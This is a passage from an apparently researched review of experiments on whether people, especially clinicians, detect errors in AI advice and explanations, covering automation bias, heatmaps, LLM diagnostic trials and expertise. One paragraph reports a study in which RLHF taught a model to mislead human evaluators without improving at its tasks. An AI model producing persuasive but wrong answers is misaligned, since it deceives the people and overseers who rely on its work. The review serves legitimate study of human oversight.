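The last column covers only students who picked a step, and five students saw no difference between the formats. Students noticed 92–96% of the errors in every format, so the formats differed mainly in how well students could find the wrong step. The difference in false alarms between plain text and plan-then-solution is due to three readers and could easily be chance.

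The difference in localization is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to which students took part, but it may be due to the choice of traces, since each of these two formats had only six flawed ones. The errors planted in the plan-then-solution traces may have been harder to identify. None of the 12 students who found the right step in those traces classified the error as the researchers had, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. Plan-then-solution traces also present the same reasoning twice, first in the plan and then in the solution, so readers may disagree about where a mistake is located.

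Seeing the same problem six times must also have helped. A student who had read a sound version knew the answer and could look for whatever differed. Students noticed 25 of 26 errors in the direct answers, a format designed to show no reasoning, which suggests that this happened, though the problems were also easy enough for many students to solve alone. Lim and colleagues randomized the order of the formats, so the repetition shouldn't favour any one of them, but the high detection rates wouldn't carry over to someone who reads a single trace.

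Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that serve them less well. But plan-then-solution won the overall vote by just two votes, and students' answers to narrower questions suggest they had a fair idea of which formats helped them find mistakes. Asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 chose plain text and 6 chose plan-then-solution. For locating an error, 13 chose the series of smaller questions, 10 chose plain text and 5 chose plan-then-solution, which roughly matches how well they did with each format. Ease of finding mistakes wasn't what made them confident, though. Asked which format made them feel most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose plan-then-solution and only 4 chose plain text.

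The two experiments may have reached different conclusions because they changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the solution the same and made it easier to navigate. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write a new text for each format, and some of those texts gave the reader more to check. A more structured on-screen layout may therefore help readers even if adding structure to the argument does not.

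### From planted errors to real ones

Experimenters who plant errors need them to be clear enough to score. A model's own errors may be more plausible, particularly if its training rewarded it for convincing people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It reports that the model was no better at its tasks after the training, but that the error rate of people evaluating its work rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming.

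Real errors could also be easier to spot than planted ones in some traces, since a planted error sits in an otherwise tidy argument. But Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in unaltered explanations from six models, so experiments with equal numbers of each error type probably overstate how many natural errors people would notice.

Real traces are also much longer. The solutions in the experiments by Zhou and Lim had about three to seven steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a tool for traces of dozens to over a hundred steps. They first asked nine experienced users to find errors in an example. The users complained that it was long and repetitive, and several couldn't connect premises to conclusions once the model had started revising its earlier steps. Before checking a statement in such a trace, a reader has to work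 out whether the model later revised it.

Perhaps the biggest difference from everyday use is that participants in these experiments know there are errors to find. Under the trade-off described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, checking a trace justifies 18 times as much effort when nine traces in ten are wrong as when one in twenty is, other things being equal. Most people who use AI at work or at home are much closer to the second situation, and nobody has asked them to look for mistakes.

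Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a chatbot's answers in a setting closer to ordinary use. Their 177 participants studied introductory statistics with the chatbot, an online textbook and a search engine. They could press a button to report a problem with any answer, and earned a small bonus for reports. The university's account of the study, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), puts the average chance of reporting an error at about 15%. Participants who met errors got 25–30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who didn't. Unlike the undergraduates in the maths experiments, who were checking schoolwork, these participants were learning the subject from the chatbot that misled them, so the low reporting rate reflects what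 they knew as well as how alert they were.

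## Randomized studies of clinicians shown an AI's explanation

Clinicians have the subject knowledge that those statistics learners lacked, and most of the evidence on experts comes from medicine. Hospitals and journals hold many past cases with a known diagnosis, so researchers can score every decision. Licences and years in practice make it fairly clear who counts as an expert. An AI's mistake can also kill a patient, so regulators and hospitals want to know whether a doctor would notice it. Most of these studies use vignettes, which are short written cases with test results and sometimes images.

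### Heatmaps that pointed at bone

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, participants saw two cases without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, then six with an AI's predictions, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

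Three of the six AI cases showed predictions from an ordinary model, and the other three showed predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half of the participants also saw a heatmap over the chest X-ray that showed which areas had most influenced the prediction. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age.

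Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who realized from the heatmap that the model was using the wrong features, and ignored its advice, should have ended up near the baseline, so the heatmaps could have recovered about 11 points. They recovered 2.3, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, which is compatible with no benefit and with recovering well over half of the loss. That interval is too wide to show that heatmaps are useless, but the study does show that they are a poor safeguard, because clinicians who saw them still did much worse with the biased model than with no AI.

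Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the flaw obvious on purpose and was surprised that participants didn't react to it. Her explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap is as well as what this one shows. The participants would all know that bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, but they also had to know that the colours marked what the prediction was based on and not, say, areas worth a second look. Fok and Weld's theory suggests another explanation. A heatmap in the wrong place shows that the model had a bad reason for its prediction, but not whether the patient has pneumonia, so the clinician still has to make the diagnosis.

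The model's predictions were based only on the X-ray, while the clinicians could also read the patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results. The biased predictions still misled them, mostly by causing them to diagnose conditions that the patient didn't have.

These results also show how much depends on the error rate. If a share b of an AI's predictions are biased in this way and the rest are ordinary, its average effect on accuracy without heatmaps is

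2.9 × (1 − b) − 11.3 × b

This is positive as long as fewer than about 20% of the predictions are biased, or about 33% with heatmaps. Both limits are rough. The AI was biased in half of the cases the clinicians saw, and they might behave differently if it were biased less often.

A smaller study with 35 neurosurgeons also found little benefit from image explanations. Each surgeon read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. According to the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about one in six, at low risk of bias.

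### Giving doctors a language model

A language model can give its reasons in words that doctors can read without special training. The first well-known trial of such a model for diagnosis had a disappointing result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Graders scored each physician's three most likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

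The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, much higher than the physicians who had access to it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have done better with training in how to write prompts.

Later trials found larger benefits:

| Trial | With AI | Without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
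| Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Physicians in Pakistan with AI training, 58 | 71.4% | 42.6% | 11.5 points above physicians with AI |
| Custom system, AI answers first, 27 physicians | 85% | 75% | 87% |
| Custom system, physician answers first, 43 physicians | 82% | 75% | 87% |

The second row comes from *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025). All of its participants had received AI training, so the trial can't show that training caused the difference. The physicians without AI also scored far lower than those in the American trial, which left more room for improvement.

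The last two rows come from Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), who reused the vignettes and scoring method from the first trial. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, and critique each. The 75% is the score of the physicians in the last row before they saw the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Some of their improvement might come from a second look at the case, although the AI-first group did at least as well without one.

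Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's supposedly independent opinion was often influenced by the physician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI answered first and in 48% when the physician did. A doctor may therefore take the AI's answer as confirmation when it only repeats her own guess.

AI help with treatment decisions was moderately useful. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to the 2026 review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

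None of these trials compared doctors who saw an answer and an explanation to doctors who saw the same answer alone. They measured the effect of giving doctors a language model, and explanations are only part of what the model provides.

### Did step-by-step reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) varied the AI's explanation. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 cases. Each case consisted of a short description and one or two CT or MRI images from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. The quiz is multiple-choice, but the radiologists had to type in a diagnosis.

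The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no AI. The second saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, averaging about 63 words. The third saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The list and the reasoning each ran to about 200 words, far shorter than the traces of current reasoning models.

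Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians "to identify and correct potential errors" in the AI's diagnoses. If they are right, this would be some of the best evidence that experts can check an AI's reasoning against what they know.

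However, the groups didn't receive equally good advice. The researchers had GPT-4 produce each format separately, and its diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with reasoning, 15 with the short answer, and 13 for the first item on the ranked list. The paper reports how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI, with separate figures for right and wrong explanations. For the short answer and the reasoning, only one set of counts fits these percentages and the group sizes, which makes it possible to combine them:

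| What radiologists saw | AI's diagnosis right | Matched right diagnoses | Matched wrong diagnoses | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer (24 people) | 15 of 20 | 88.9% | 28.3% | +5.0 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning (23) | 16 of 20 | 92.4% | 30.4% | +12.2 points |
| Ranked list (30) | 13 of 20 | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% | +2.5 points |

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning repeated its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the short answer. If the first group had used the reasoning to catch errors, they should have repeated fewer of them.

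The counts also show where the 7.2 points came from. Correct diagnoses in cases where the AI was right made up 73.9% of all answers in the reasoning group and 66.7% in the short-answer group. The difference is 7.2 points, which is the whole advantage. Three or four of these points are due to the AI being right in one more case, and most of the rest to radiologists agreeing with right diagnoses slightly more often. (The reasoning group had four cases with wrong advice and the short-answer group had five, so the reasoning group may have found the right diagnosis slightly more often per case.)

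Discrimination would still improve if agreement with right advice rose and agreement with wrong advice stayed the same. Discrimination (d′) was about 1.95 with reasoning and 1.80 with the short answer, but the margin of error on the difference is at least ±0.4. The data therefore provide no real evidence of an improvement, though they can't rule out a useful one.

Spitzer and colleagues ran two checks to account for the unequal advice. The first included only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI, and reasoning had no significant advantage. These percentages fit a set of just eight cases, and the AI was apparently right in all of them. With so few cases, the check could easily miss a real benefit from reasoning, and it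 didn't test whether clinicians catch the AI's errors.

On these cases, 77.6% of the radiologists without AI gave the right diagnosis, so most of the agreement with correct advice in the other groups probably didn't come from relying on the AI.

The second check used all 20 cases and adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right. Clinicians' odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the short answer (interval 1.1 to 2.5). But the AI was wrong on different cases in each format, and the adjustment doesn't make those cases equally hard. The check also gives one average effect for right and wrong advice together, so it can't show that the benefit came from clinicians spotting the AI's mistakes.

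The radiologists' agreement with correct diagnoses also gives reason to doubt that they checked the AI's reasoning closely. Judging by the counts, half of the 16 correct diagnoses came with reasoning that the researchers had classed as incorrect. Radiologists agreed with 94.0% of these diagnoses and with 90.8% of the correct diagnoses that came with correct reasoning, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have had little influence on their decisions. Agreeing wasn't a mistake, since the diagnoses were right and a radiologist who recognizes a disease on the image doesn't need the AI's reasons.

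The finding that radiologists did better with step-by-step advice than with no AI still holds, but the reason is probably that they received good advice and mostly took it. The AI alone did better than any of the groups, so no format achieved complementary performance.

### Lists and layouts

When the first diagnosis on the ranked list was wrong, the radiologists still gave it 63–80% of the time. This is surprising because a list of alternatives should encourage a doctor to consider them. In three of those seven cases, the right diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give an impression of completeness, so the reader stops looking for others. That could explain why radiologists didn't think of a diagnosis missing from the list, but not why they passed over the right one when it was second.

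Another possibility is that the list's errors were harder to recognize. Its first item was wrong in seven cases, compared with four or five for the other formats, and some of the extra errors may have been diagnoses that looked plausible on the image. An experiment would have to present the same wrong diagnosis in every format to separate the effect of the format from that of the error.

The explanations in Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment also covered every option, and they seemed to help students correct the AI's mistakes. But they related each option to the argument in the question, while the radiologists' list ranked the options by likelihood. Readers who see a ranking may assume that someone has already compared the options for them.

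Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, compared layouts more directly. They asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose 40 lung cases each with a conversational AI that gave its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The layout had no significant effect on accuracy. But the doctors chose from three options and were right 97.5% of the time with a reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, so a better layout could hardly have raised their accuracy. The layout did affect how the doctors felt about the AI. Highlighted text received the highest trust ratings and was the most popular, while the decision tree took the least mental effort.

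### Errors planted in the advice

Researchers in a trial in Pakistan planted errors, whereas the errors in the radiology experiment were GPT-4's own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial registration republished by MedPath lists Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences as the principal investigator.

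Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with other sources. The researchers provided error-free recommendations to half of the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the rest. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
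|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

(The score for the top diagnosis gives half marks for a reasonable alternative, so it isn't the share of physicians who were right.)

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. The drop must have been larger among the physicians who read the flawed recommendations. The errors lowered scores even though the physicians had received twenty hours of training.

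The trial's conclusion is that flawed advice causes automation bias, but its design can't quite show this. The comparison group received correct advice, which improves scores. Physicians with flawed advice would therefore score lower than this group even if they recognized every error and fell back on their own judgement. A third group without AI would have shown whether the errors misled physicians or only deprived them of help.

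In the earlier trial from Pakistan, physicians, who also had AI training, scored 42.6% without AI. In the later trial, an estimated 28-point drop from 84.9% gives a score of about 57% on the cases with planted errors. If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, which is uncertain, physicians with flawed advice still did better than those with none. This is possible because a recommendation with a wrong diagnosis can still contain useful evidence and sensible next steps, and physicians earn credit for both. A physician can therefore score well on reasoning and still give a patient the wrong diagnosis.

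It is also unclear what part the explanations played, since no group saw the recommendations without them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. In the radiology experiment, which comes close to such a test, the longer reasoning led to no more agreement with wrong diagnoses than the short answer did. Qazi's group has since turned to preventing automation bias, with a trial of a behavioural nudge in 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

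### The same advice with nonsense reasons

Researchers can test whether clinicians pay attention to the content of an explanation by keeping the advice the same and corrupting the reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a small, non-randomized study that did this with insulin doses. Eight clinicians went through the same 40 cases three times, at least a week apart: first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The explanation listed the items in the patient's record that had pushed the dose up or down, such as recent blood sugar readings.

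| | No AI | AI's dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the experts' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1–10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians' error fell from 1.01 to 0.89 units when they were also shown the explanation, but the change was not statistically significant. Some of it could also be due to practice with the cases, because everyone saw the explanation last. Most of the improvement was among the less experienced clinicians, but confidence rose among the more experienced ones too.

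He and colleagues then replaced the explanations for ten cases with faulty ones by shuffling the list so that each item received another item's influence on the dose. A high blood sugar reading might appear as a reason to give less insulin. Experts checked that none of the shuffled items happened to make medical sense. The clinicians didn't know that anything was wrong.

The faulty explanations reduced the benefit of the AI and in some cases turned it into harm, especially for the less experienced clinicians. So the clinicians were responding to the content of the explanations, not just to their presence. In the heatmap study, by contrast, obviously irrelevant explanations made no clear difference, perhaps because a patch of colour is harder for a doctor to judge than a list of named items.

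It's less clear that the faulty explanations led to worse doses, because the measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A doctor who reads that high blood sugar is a reason to give less insulin may rightly become less sure of the AI but keep the same dose, and her benefit score can still fall. To distinguish this from real harm, the study would need to report accuracy and confidence separately, and even then eight clinicians and ten cases would be too few for a firm answer.

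### What a written case leaves out

The four main studies differ in what they can show about explanations:

| Study | Clinicians | Bad advice | Comparison that bears on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 | Biased model in 3 of 6 cases | Same predictions with and without a heatmap |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 | 4 to 7 of 20 cases | Formats that also differed in accuracy |
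| Qazi's trial of planted errors | 44 | 3 of 6 cases in one group | None |
| He and colleagues | 8 | None planted in the doses | Sound and shuffled reasons, in a fixed order |

Only the first study was both randomized and kept the advice the same across conditions, and it tested heatmaps. No study here randomly assigned clinicians to see the same language model diagnoses with or without the model's reasoning and included enough wrong diagnoses to measure how clinicians responded to them. Such a trial would be simple to run. Researchers would collect the model's step-by-step answers once, then remove the reasoning for half of the participants.

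In the three larger studies, between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong or biased, far more than a hospital would accept from a tool. As in the experiments on finding errors in reasoning, participants may have looked more closely than they would at work, so clinicians could accept bad advice more often in everyday practice than they did in these studies.

The models are also older than those doctors can use now. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which a newer model reasoned about cases better than physicians did. As models improve, following their advice becomes a better policy on average. The remaining errors may be ones doctors are also likely to make, in which case reading the model's reasoning would expose fewer of them.

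The biggest omission in these studies is a patient whom doctors can question. Most randomized evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out. In that study, an AI instead made suggestions during simulated consultations, while the doctors were still asking questions and forming their first ideas about the diagnosis.

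In a vignette, someone has already decided which facts matter and written them down. The doctor can't press on the swollen calf, ask whether the patient has had trouble with that knee before, or send him for a scan. The doctor can learn about the cyst only if the description mentions it, and a language model given the same description gets that information too. So trials of this kind give doctors almost no private knowledge, and can't show whether an AI's reasoning would lead them to neglect such knowledge, as it did to some extent with the hiring managers.

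## Prior knowledge: how far expertise protects against bad advice

The clinicians in these trials couldn't question a patient, but they differed a good deal in what they already knew. A consultant who has read thousands of scans may see the same suggestion and reasons as a first-year resident. One prediction is that the consultant will check the suggestion better, because she more often knows the answer and notices when a reason conflicts with medical knowledge. A rival prediction is that specialist reasoning will sway her more, because it resembles her own. These predictions differ most when a wrong answer comes with a professional-sounding explanation, which should help experts reject the answer if the first prediction is right but help persuade them if the second is.

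### Wrong suggestions about scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice on 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing a category presented as an AI's suggestion. The AI was simulated, and its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

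| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' mammogram ratings when the AI's suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. It helped most against false alarms, where the suggested category was too high. In those cases, an index of how far readers followed the suggestion averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. But even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. The groups also differed sharply in experience. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the 11 inexperienced readers had on average only five months' practice with mammograms.

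The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% doesn't measure the harm done by bad advice, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. Correct suggestions probably raised the first figure, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder. It's also unclear whether the experienced readers were better at spotting bad suggestions or used all suggestions less, because someone who ignores the AI and reads the image well will also agree with most of its correct answers.

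*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first problem by having nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI's errors were false alarms that commercial software had actually produced when looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Half of the scans had at least one false alarm.

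| Readers (three per group) | False alarms rated "certainly no aneurysm", without → with AI | Real aneurysms found, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 63% → 23% | 69% → 100% |
| Certified radiologists | 60% → 47% | 97% → 97% |
| Certified neuroradiologists | 63% → 63% | 94% → 97% |

The software's false alarms had no overall effect on how often the neuroradiologists dismissed these spots. The residents became much less willing to dismiss them and recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 instead of 9. But the residents also gained the most from the software, because without it they had missed almost a third of the real aneurysms. With three readers per group, one unusually careful neuroradiologist could have made a large difference.

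Experts can fairly easily check a spot that an AI has marked on a scan, but they also seem to be vulnerable to errors of omission, where the AI marks nothing for them to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

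### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

These experiments compared right answers with wrong ones, not answers with and without reasons. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) added reasons in dermatologists' own terms. On 3,611 images, fourteen dermatologists marked features such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole, and the researchers trained an AI to find the same features. The AI diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, when it found at least two melanoma features, and an ordinary mole otherwise. Its explanation named the features and outlined them on the image. Unlike a justification written afterwards, the listed features directly helped determine the diagnosis.

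In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first on their own, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. Adding the explanation brought it to 73.2%, which was not a significant gain. The AI alone scored 81% on its test images.

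The explanation raised dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. Overall agreement with the AI rose from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the AI was wrong, agreement went from 63.0% to 67.9%, a change that could be due to chance. Judging by the published figures, the AI was wrong on roughly 18% of the images, and agreement with its correct diagnoses went from about 80% to 82%. On these estimates, the dermatologists' ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, was about 0.5 both before and after the explanation, so there is no sign that they used the explanation for this purpose.

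A second experiment by the group was more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI gave explanations than when it didn't, a significant difference. A true benefit of one or two points would fit both results, because the first experiment doesn't rule out a gain of up to nearly three points.

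The first experiment also gives some evidence that experts make better use of explanations. Clinicians with more experience in dermoscopy, which means examining skin through a magnifying instrument, gained slightly more from them (a correlation of 0.2). The group that did best with the plain diagnosis and lost the most accuracy when an explanation was added said they rarely used dermoscopy. Perhaps they couldn't judge the features and would have done better to follow the diagnosis.

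### Does it help if the AI gives your own reasons?

Before seeing any advice, the clinicians had marked their own reasons using the same list of features. Chanda and colleagues could therefore test whether people trust an AI more when its reasons overlap with theirs. They measured the overlap as

overlap = 2 × shared features ÷ (clinician's features + AI's features)

If a clinician names three features and the AI names two, with one in common, the overlap is 0.4 (twice the number of shared features, divided by the five named in total). The average was 0.27 between clinicians and the AI and 0.28 between pairs of clinicians, so clinicians' reasons overlapped about as little with the AI's as with each other's.

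The analysis of overlap covered only cases where clinician and AI agreed on the diagnosis. Trust rose very slightly with overlap (a correlation of 0.09). The correlation was 0.23 when both diagnosed melanoma, but −0.10 when both diagnosed an ordinary mole. Agreement on the diagnosis seems to have mattered much more. Trust averaged 7.6 out of 10 when clinicians agreed with the AI and 4.8 when they didn't.

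Chanda and colleagues trace the negative result to the one dermatologist who labelled every training image. This dermatologist described most ordinary moles as "melanoma simulators", meaning moles that look like melanomas. The AI learned to do the same, and many participants disagreed with it. They could see the problem because they didn't describe moles that way themselves. If most dermatologists did, the AI's reasons would have looked good to them.

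So it matters whether overlap is a good reason for trust. Suppose a clinician and an AI each name one sign as the main reason for a diagnosis. Let a be the chance that the AI has picked a sound reason, c the chance that the clinician has, and s the chance that they pick the same bad reason if both go wrong. If they name the same sign, then

P(the reason is sound) = ac ÷ [ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)s]

If the AI's reasons are sound 80% of the time, the results are:

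| | Errors coincide a quarter of the time | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's reasons sound 70% of the time | 97% | 90% |
| Clinician's reasons sound 30% of the time | 87% | 63% |

For a good clinician, finding her own reason in the AI's explanation is real evidence. For a poor one who makes the same mistakes as the AI, it is a warning, because the reason is now less likely to be sound than the AI's reasons usually are. In general, overlap should raise confidence only if c is greater than (1 − c)s. (The formula assumes that clinician and AI don't tend to go wrong on the same cases. If they do, all four figures in the table are lower.)

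Training an AI on experts' own reasons may well worsen a problem that language models also have, because they learned from the textbooks that doctors study. When the doctor with the cyst patient finds her own reasons on the AI's list, she mostly learns that she and the model know the same textbook signs.

Chanda and colleagues' analysis can't show whether clinicians used overlap wisely, because it measured their trust but not whether the AI was right. It would need to compare how overlap affected their acceptance of the AI's correct and incorrect diagnoses.

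### Right advice with a wrong explanation

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, varied the two separately. They asked 136 people to identify 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. They used a short test to class 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts. The explanation was either a description, such as a yellow belly and a grey head, or three photographs that the AI treated as most similar to the one shown.

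The AI named the right species for six birds and the wrong one for the other six. In each group of six, three explanations matched the named species and three didn't. A mismatched description might mention a grey head that the named species doesn't have, and mismatched photographs mostly showed other species. When the AI was wrong, a matching explanation therefore supported the wrong species.

When the advice was right, non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 26 percentage points less often with mismatched photographs than with matching ones. For experts the difference was 16 points, and the evidence for it was weaker. Mismatched descriptions had little effect on either group. So expertise may have given some protection against rejecting a right answer for a bad reason, but the experiment can't establish how much.

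When the AI's advice was wrong, experts who had first named the right bird kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did. Seeing three photographs of the species the AI named apparently made the wrong answer more convincing. This is the best evidence for the prediction that experts are susceptible to bad advice backed by the kind of reasoning they use themselves, since birders routinely identify birds by comparing pictures.

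There are two reasons for caution, however. Morrison and colleagues sorted the explanations the AI had produced rather than assigning them to birds at random, so when the photographs matched the AI's wrong answer, the bird may simply have looked more like that species. Mismatched photographs could also give away the right answer. In one case the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers, which gave experts good evidence for keeping the right answer. Descriptions produced no similar effect, although they also used the features that birders look for.

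It is tempting to conclude that only experts fell for the matching photographs, because non-experts did equally badly with both kinds. But non-experts had very few right answers to abandon:

| | Right alone | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, descriptions | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |

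These percentages imply that non-experts named only 46 of 636 birds correctly at first, and the AI was wrong about perhaps half of those. That is too few to compare the two kinds of explanation. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses data from the same participants, so its results are not a replication.

With the AI's advice, the experts did better than they had alone and better than the AI, which was right half the time by design. The non-experts improved far more but ended a little below the AI, as one would expect of people who mostly followed its advice.

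### Who benefits from a list of diagnoses?

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that doctors with less specialist knowledge gained the most from AI help. The study included 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels, from doctors just out of residency to consultants in blood diseases. Each diagnosed five cases, first using only real admission records, then with ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1 added, and then with the model's reasoning and analysis added.

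The suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of the two groups without specialist experience. With this help, these doctors no longer scored significantly below the specialists, whose scores started high and didn't significantly improve. The reasoning added no significant benefit for any group, but with seven doctors per level, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

Most of the benefit disappeared when the list left out the correct diagnosis, which Yu and colleagues call a "biased" list. With these lists, the odds that a physician's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times as high as with lists that included the diagnosis, and about 54 times as high after the reasoning appeared. Both estimates are extremely imprecise, with intervals from about 6 or 7 to several thousand.

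Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that biased output misleads doctors and that reasoning doesn't correct it. But a list without the right diagnosis can hardly help doctors find it, so we would expect no improvement even if nobody believed the list. Their measure also combines answers that got worse with answers that stayed the same, and only answers that got worse could show that the list misled someone. The doctors rated biased output as less useful, but they did so after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had recognized the problem in time.

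### The cost of relying on your own judgement

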